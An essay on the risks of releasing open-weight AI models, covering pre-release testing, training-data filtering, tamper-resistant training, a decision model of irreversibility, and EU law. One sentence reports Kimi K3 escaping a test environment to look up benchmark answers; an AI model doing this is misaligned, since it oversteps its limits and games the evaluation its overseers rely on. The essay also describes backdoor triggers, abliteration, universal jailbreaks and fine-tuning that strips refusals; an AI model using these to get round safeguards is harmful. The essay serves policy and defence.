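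A clean test result also applies only to the file the testers examined, so 3,000 refusals from the original Alder put no upper limit on how often an altered copy might comply.

### A sequence of checks

The developer has the most freedom before training begins, so the checks should start with the *training data*. An audit of Alder's data would record where each batch came from, remove duplicates, and search for passwords, telephone numbers, pirated books and documents somebody may have planted. At this point the developer can delete the old email, and no version of Alder will contain it. However, Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filtering failed, and may then have to start again.

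Developers can begin *memorization tests* during training. They have the training text, so they can test any passage in it, and they should start with those most likely to cause harm, such as private contact details and widely copied books.

The developer can also test for memorization by planting invented records in the training data. Suppose it adds 300 made-up telephone numbers, a third of them once, a third ten times and a third a hundred times. If the trained model reproduces none of the numbers that appeared once but most of those that appeared a hundred times, the developer knows to worry about real records that are repeated many times. It can then remove the duplicates and resume training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that text. Unlearning, which adjusts the trained model so that it stops producing the text, takes less computation but may only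 hide the text.

For *backdoor checks*, the developer has an advantage over later testers. When a scanner flags a string as a possible trigger, the developer can search the training data for it, read the documents that contain it and find out who supplied them. It can then delete those documents and retrain from a clean checkpoint. It should also test different dates, input lengths and kinds of hardware, since known backdoors have used all three as triggers. A clean result is weaker evidence here than in the memorization tests because the developer doesn't know what it is looking for.

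Outside testers come next, because a developer can miss flaws that it never thought to look for. Constantin writes that Kimi K3, for example, drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends audits with full access to the model, since testers who can only send prompts cannot judge what happens when someone modifies the weights. Alder's auditors should be able to fine-tune the model on harmful material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to publish what they find. Before release, the developer can still respond to their report by changing the data, retraining, releasing only a smaller model or keeping Alder on its own servers.

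The developer should then make and test the *derivatives* that other people are bound to make. It could fine-tune Alder on harmless letters, quantize it in the common 4-bit formats, merge it with a related model, and repeat the earlier tests on each result. Some developers publish a low-precision file themselves. Amazon's Hugging Face page for Ergo, for instance, is tagged with a 4-bit format. A developer that does this should test the low-precision file first, because it is the one people will download. If one format weakens Alder's refusals, the developer can publish its own copy in a better format and warn against the other. The hobbyist can still use the worse format, but she may well prefer a ready-made file.

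### Hosted access as the last test

The final step is to offer the model through a chat page or API for a while before publishing the weights. Large numbers of users will then try things that no tester thought of. Suppose Alder has a flaw that appears once in 100,000 conversations. A laboratory test with 3,000 conversations has a 3% chance of encountering it. Moonshot's hosted period for K3.1 Pro lasted twelve days. If the public has 100,000 conversations a day with Alder for that long, the flaw should appear about twelve times. This helps only if someone monitoring the conversations notices the flaw.

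If the developer finds a flaw, it can retrain the model, postpone the release or cancel it. After retraining, it has to repeat the earlier checks, because training that fixes one reply also changes others. The hash of the published file should match that of the last file tested.

Ordinary hosted access reveals little about how a model behaves once its weights are altered. The developer can learn more by letting customers fine-tune the hosted model on their own data. Casper and colleagues suggest not restricting that data, because the aim is to see realistic misuse. They also suggest that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data, but this may be too optimistic. An attacker who expects the weights to be released in two weeks has a reason to wait, because a developer that sees his work might cancel the release.

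There are also technical ways to grant partial access. In *split deployment*, users run some layers of the model themselves while the developer keeps the others on its servers. But attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. *Hardware locking* ties a model to particular secure chips, which many users don't have. *Homomorphic encryption* allows computation on encrypted numbers, so a developer could in principle release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has prepared. According to Casper and colleagues, it is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of Alder. For most developers, a plain hosted period is the realistic choice.

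### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Tests find flaws that already exist, while data filtering is meant to prevent one kind by removing hazardous material from the training data. If the filtering works, an attacker has to teach the model the dangerous subject, rather than just undo a refusal to discuss what it has already learned.

The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The team trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. According to the UK AI Security Institute, filtering was more than ten times as effective against this attack as defences added after training, without significantly reducing performance. The institute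 also reports that Anthropic found filtering reduced harmful capabilities while leaving useful ones intact.

The study's multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. This is hard to avoid when hazardous documents are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a collection of a billion documents contains 100,000 hazardous ones, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would remove 99,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, and miss 1,000 hazardous ones. Developers face the same trade-off between missing hazardous documents and losing harmless ones.

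Later results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They think success depends on the details of the filter and on what it removes. Removing a whole area of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Filtering has also done little to control general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, because those don't depend on a particular body of knowledge.

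Hacking is a difficult case for filtering, because the same knowledge serves attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers. Casper and colleagues called it an open question. Figures that Moonshot published later suggest that removing security material late in training doesn't achieve much if the model still learns to code well. Alder's developer could probably use filtering to keep Alder ignorant of dangerous virology, but not to stop it from writing malicious software.

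A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still get it by reading. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers included a text containing the answer in the prompt, and many current models can search the web for such texts themselves. Keeping that knowledge out of a model might still help, because people who don't know a field are worse than experts at finding and judging sources in it. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether the same is true of large models.

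Even a tenfold improvement may not hinder attackers much. Casper and colleagues write that an attack that takes thousands of training steps instead of hundreds may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training material. Finding it could be harder than the training itself for biology, but not for hacking, because so much of that material is public.

### Training a model to resist tampering

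The other approach lets the model learn as usual, then trains it so that later attempts to remove its safeguards fail. A prominent example is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). The training software simulates an attack by briefly fine-tuning the model for harm. It then measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. In simplified form, it looks for weights *W* that minimise

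loss = ordinary loss(*W*) + λ × safety loss(*W* after a simulated attack)

The first term preserves the model's normal abilities, and λ sets how much of them the developer is prepared to give up for protection.

The simulated attack is the weak point, because a real attacker can train for longer or choose a method that the software never simulated. Casper and colleagues observe that TAR and similar defences each train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that more varied attacks might give broader protection. Later tests have been discouraging. The TamperBench team, for example, found that TAR reduced the harm somewhat but ruined much of the model's general ability. The UK AI Security Institute writes that an attacker can undo current methods of this kind in minutes, with a few dozen training examples.

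An unusual idea is to teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals receives instructions that don't work. Researchers can plant such beliefs, but the model doesn't always apply them in other contexts, and changing one fact can distort its knowledge of related ones. An attacker could also fine-tune the model on correct information.

The UK AI Security Institute compares all these methods in its guidance and rates training data curation and full-access audits among the most important, because curation reduces the risk and audits measure how much remains. The ratings are the best guesses of the institute's own researchers. The institute also helped produce *Deep Ignorance* and tests models itself, so it is not a neutral judge of either method. But the ratings fit the outside evidence fairly well, since filtering has had at least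 some success against fine-tuning and tamper-resistant training has had very little.

The institute still recommends releasing filters with the weights, although anyone can switch them off. The filters can prevent accidents and hinder unskilled users, and a company such as the insurer can build them into its product from the start.

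## How much should permanence weigh in the decision to release?

Alder may pass all of these checks and still contain a flaw that nobody found. Its developer must then decide whether to publish weights that it can never take back. If the developer keeps the model hosted instead, it can still publish the weights next month. Economists have studied choices between reversible and irreversible options for more than fifty years, often using land as the example.

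### The value of waiting

A government that leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it builds the dam now, it can't get the valley back. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry, also in 1974, showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the valley's worth should therefore be more reluctant to build than one who treats today's best estimate as certain.

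Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Releasing weights clearly involves the first two. It is less clear whether the developer would learn anything by waiting, and a small example with invented numbers shows how much this affects the value of delay.

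Suppose Alder will be useful for two periods. Publishing the weights produces benefits worth 10 in each period, and offering only hosted access produces 6. There is a 10% chance that Alder has a hidden flaw, which does damage *L* if the weights are ever public. While Alder is hosted, the flaw does no damage, because the developer can respond to it. If the flaw exists, hosting Alder for the first period reveals it with probability *d*.

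Releasing at once is worth

20 − 0.1*L*

The developer could instead host Alder for the first period and then release it unless the flaw has turned up. It earns 6 in the first period. In the second, there is a 0.1*d* chance that it has found the flaw, in which case it keeps Alder hosted and earns 6 again. Otherwise it releases the weights and earns 10, with a 0.1(1 − *d*) chance that the flaw is there and nobody noticed. The total is

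6 + 0.1*d* × 6 + (1 − 0.1*d*) × 10 − 0.1(1 − *d*)*L* = 16 − 0.4*d* − 0.1(1 − *d*)*L*

Releasing at once is therefore better than waiting when

*L* < 40/*d* + 4

That limit is 44 if the hosted period is certain to reveal the flaw, 84 if the chance is one in two, and 404 if it is one in ten. As *d* approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, because the developer gives up benefits worth 4 by waiting, learns almost nothing, and then releases the same model with the same risk.

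That doesn't make immediate release safe. The developer can also keep Alder hosted in both periods. This plan is worth 12, which is better than immediate release whenever *L* is above 80. The best of the three plans is as follows.

| Chance that hosting reveals the flaw (*d*) | Release at once | Host first, then decide | Keep hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *L* below 44 | *L* above 44 | Never best |
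| 0.8 | *L* below 54 | *L* from 54 to 184 | *L* above 184 |
| 0.5 | *L* below 80 | Never best | *L* above 80 |
| Near 0 | *L* below 80 | Never best | *L* above 80 |

If *L* = 100 and hosting is certain to reveal the flaw, immediate release is worth 10, permanent hosting 12, and waiting 15.6. The 3.6 difference between waiting and permanent hosting is the quasi-option value, which Traeger (2014) describes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* as the value of learning given that one has preserved the choice.

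If hosting has only an even chance of revealing the flaw, the quasi-option value is zero, because the developer would keep Alder hosted whether or not the flaw appeared. If no flaw appears in the first period, the chance that one exists falls from 10% to about 5.3%. The expected damage from release is then 5.3, still more than the 4 that release would add.

In the example, the developer gains information only while waiting. In practice, a release also produces information, because outsiders can examine a model more closely when they have its weights. The developer can get part of this benefit by first releasing a smaller version of Alder, which can usually do less harm. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019.

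### Reasons to give permanence great weight

Attacks improve while released weights stay the same, and a hosted period mainly reveals flaws that today's users can find. Future improvements in attacks therefore make a serious flaw more likely and lower *d*. This strengthens the case for keeping Alder hosted but weakens the case for postponing its release by only a few weeks.

The people harmed may also have had no say in the decision. Suppose *L* is 100, but the developer would bear only 20 of it, through lawsuits and lost reputation. A developer that considers only its own losses should release at once, however informative a hosted period would be, while one that counts everyone's losses should never release at once. Developers can also be too reluctant to release, because much of the benefit of an open release goes to people who pay them nothing.

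Z.ai's GLM 5.3 has built attacks on Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that such an attack took only $1,000 of computing power. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal saved passwords. Firefox has about 200 million users, most of whom have probably never heard of Z.ai.

How soon such abilities spread depends on how far open-weight models lag closed ones. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the group's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171.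 Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, using its own tests and earlier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares that with six to ten months for most of 2025. The July and October estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened after July.

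AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a result it published on 1 December suggests what they need to prepare for. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

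Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might have been harder to attack.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which OpenAI's customers can't do but anyone holding an open-weight model's weights can. If the six-to-seven-month gap holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, would appear in May or June 2027. This is a rough projection, and AISI warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that closed models had made in April.

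A released model can become less dangerous over time, even though copies of it are permanent. Its skill at attacking software loses value as defenders fix the vulnerabilities it can find. Anthropic used this argument when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Dangerous biological knowledge may keep its value for longer, because people can't update their immune systems the way they update software.

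### Does the release add anything new?

The main argument for giving permanence less weight is that only the risk a release adds should count against it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They call the added risk *marginal risk* and measure it against what people can already do with closed models and existing tools such as web search. They acknowledge that a developer can't withdraw access to released weights, but they argue that studies of misuse often showed that an open model could help an attacker but did not assess how much harm the attacker could do anyway.

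In the example, suppose a flaw in Alder would allow damage of 100, but attackers could already do 80 of that with models on their laptops. Only the remaining 20 counts against release, and the developer should release at once. By the same reasoning, permanence is less of a concern over time. Alder 1.0 will still exist in 2030, but a criminal who wants help with malware will presumably use a newer model.

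One objection is that the standard gets easier to meet with every release. In their opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that OpenAI's use of it for gpt-oss looks sensible but is based on "a moving target", and note that no outsider oversaw the decision. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Comparing every new model with what was available on a fixed date would stop the standard from shifting, but somebody would have to choose and justify the date.

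The argument applies to some flaws much better than others. It works well for malware, because many models can write it. It doesn't work for a person's telephone number that Alder memorized, since other models probably don't have the number, or for a backdoor, which is specific to Alder and its derivatives. In both of these cases, the release adds all of the harm. A developer could reasonably give permanence little weight when judging Alder's general abilities and a great deal when deciding whether its training data is clean enough for release.

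### Do open weights help defenders?

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, argues that they do. It had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, among them OpenAI and Google, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that the letter responded to news that the Trump administration was considering banning domestic use of Chinese open models.

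The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, so that they can detect and simulate attacks. With open weights, a bank can run the model on its own servers and keep details of its own security weaknesses private. It may also pay less, but attackers get the same prices. In AISI's July comparison, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

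Attackers have an advantage over defenders with the same model because users take time to install fixes. Mozilla had already written fixes for the Firefox vulnerabilities that GLM 5.3 exploited. A better model could help Mozilla write fixes sooner, but it wouldn't make users install them faster. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did, means some fixes can be written and installed before attackers have the model. It also lets the developer decide who counts as a defender, which leaves out many small organisations.

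The letter also claims that many teams can find and remedy vulnerabilities in open models. The claim about finding them is well supported, since much of the research on jailbreaks and backdoors would be impossible without weights. But vulnerabilities can be remedied only in successor models and in copies whose owners install a mitigation. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

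Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that open-weight models run on and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. Anthropic reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. One of those techniques was abliteration, which nobody can use on Claude without its weights. Wright reports that the original GLM-5.3 scored about 90% on three tests of refusing dangerous requests, and the altered version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more firmly, but on present evidence that would have done little to stop abliteration. Anthropic's comparison therefore mostly reflects a weakness of open weights in general rather than carelessness by Z.ai.

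### Are hosted models any safer?

The letter's signatories also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that they can be stolen. AISI's research supports the point that hosting a model doesn't remove its flaws. In February 2026, it introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

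However, a developer that hosts its model can respond to such a jailbreak. That is an advantage if the company notices the attack and cares enough to act. If it does neither, its customers may be worse off than Alder's, who could at least test the weights themselves and add a filter.

Theft weakens the contrast further. Once a thief publishes stolen weights, they are as permanent as released ones, and the developer has had none of the benefits of openness. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals and publishes Alder while it is hosted, a 10% chance of a flaw, and *L* = 100, theft adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 to the expected loss from hosting. That is small compared with the expected loss of 10 from immediate release, but it would be larger for a developer with poor security.

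### The value of a copy that nobody can change

Permanence also has benefits. AISI notes that it gives users a dependable base that the provider can't alter or discontinue, which is what the hospital wants after months of validation. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on exactly the model a colleague used.

A permanent copy also protects its users if a vendor withdraws a good model for bad reasons, such as to get customers to buy a more expensive one. A policy that treats permanence only as a drawback leaves out this benefit.

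The hospital could get this stability without public weights. A vendor could sell it a private copy, or promise to keep one version running for ten years and deposit the weights with a third party in case the company fails. These arrangements would keep the number of copies small enough to trace. But they cost money and depend on contracts, so they suit a hospital better than a graduate student. A fixed copy also keeps its flaws. The hospital can manage these by testing and restricting its model, but people outside the hospital can't do the same with copies that others hold.

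### What policymakers have proposed

President Biden's executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, to study powerful models with widely available weights. In July 2024, the NTIA reported that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting such models or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on risks and be ready to act. Özcan and colleagues record that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

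This kind of monitoring lets governments learn from one release before the next. It works well when each new model adds only a little risk, because the risk from models already released is tolerable and the lessons apply to stronger ones. It would work badly if capabilities jumped, because the first evidence of a serious danger might come from a model whose weights nobody could withdraw.

Özcan and colleagues of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose deciding before release instead. Under their tiered scheme, a developer may open a model only as far as the developer can show is safe. Most models could stay fully open. One that exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value might go only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do. Other people could use the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept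 that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

The scheme treats irreversibility more directly than the NTIA's, but its tiers are not equally reversible. A verified researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, as happened with the original LLaMA. With sandboxed access, the developer can still withdraw access, but researchers can't run experiments that need the weights themselves. The proposal also leaves it to AI safety institutes and outside experts to work out the thresholds. Until they agree on some, one company may withhold a model as too dangerous while another gives away an equivalent one.

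### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets fewer requirements for some open releases. A company doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires if it releases a general-purpose model under a free and open licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

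This exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that it does if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

If Alder's developer trained its 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on a similar number of tokens, took nearly 4 × 10²⁵. A new model of Llama's size would therefore fall under the stricter rules, but Alder would not unless the European Commission designated it separately.

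Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whether or not the developer can still withdraw the model, though openness affects how it can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The code encourages developers of these models to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on them.

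The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That is a strong power over a hosted model, but with Alder, the Commission would have the most influence if it raised its concerns before the release.

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring a patch. It sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Makers must deal with vulnerabilities promptly, including by providing free security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the original timetable, makers had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027.

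It is unclear whether these rules cover Alder's weights. The Act defines software in terms of computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. A regulator might reply that the weights do the job code does in other products, and that Alder's download includes some code anyway. Coverage also depends on whether the developer supplies the model commercially. Giving Alder away to attract customers to a paid API may count as commercial supply, while a university that publishes a model for research would probably be outside the Act.

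If the Act does apply, the developer would have to offer a fix for a vulnerability such as the hidden-instruction flaw, probably by publishing Alder 1.1. The Act lets a developer fix only the newest version, provided that users of older versions can get it free and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. A version that needed more memory might fail that condition. The developer could comply and still leave most copies unrepaired, because it only has to offer an update, and people who hold the weights don't have to install it.

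The Act may do more good through companies that sell products containing Alder. A firm that sells claims-handling software to insurers must, as the maker of that product, deal with vulnerabilities in its components, even those someone else wrote. It can also reach its customers, so when it learns that Alder follows hidden instructions, it can ship a mitigation or a different model as an ordinary software update. The hobbyist who gives away her quantized copy probably has no such duty, and neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act is likely to make her warn the people who downloaded it.
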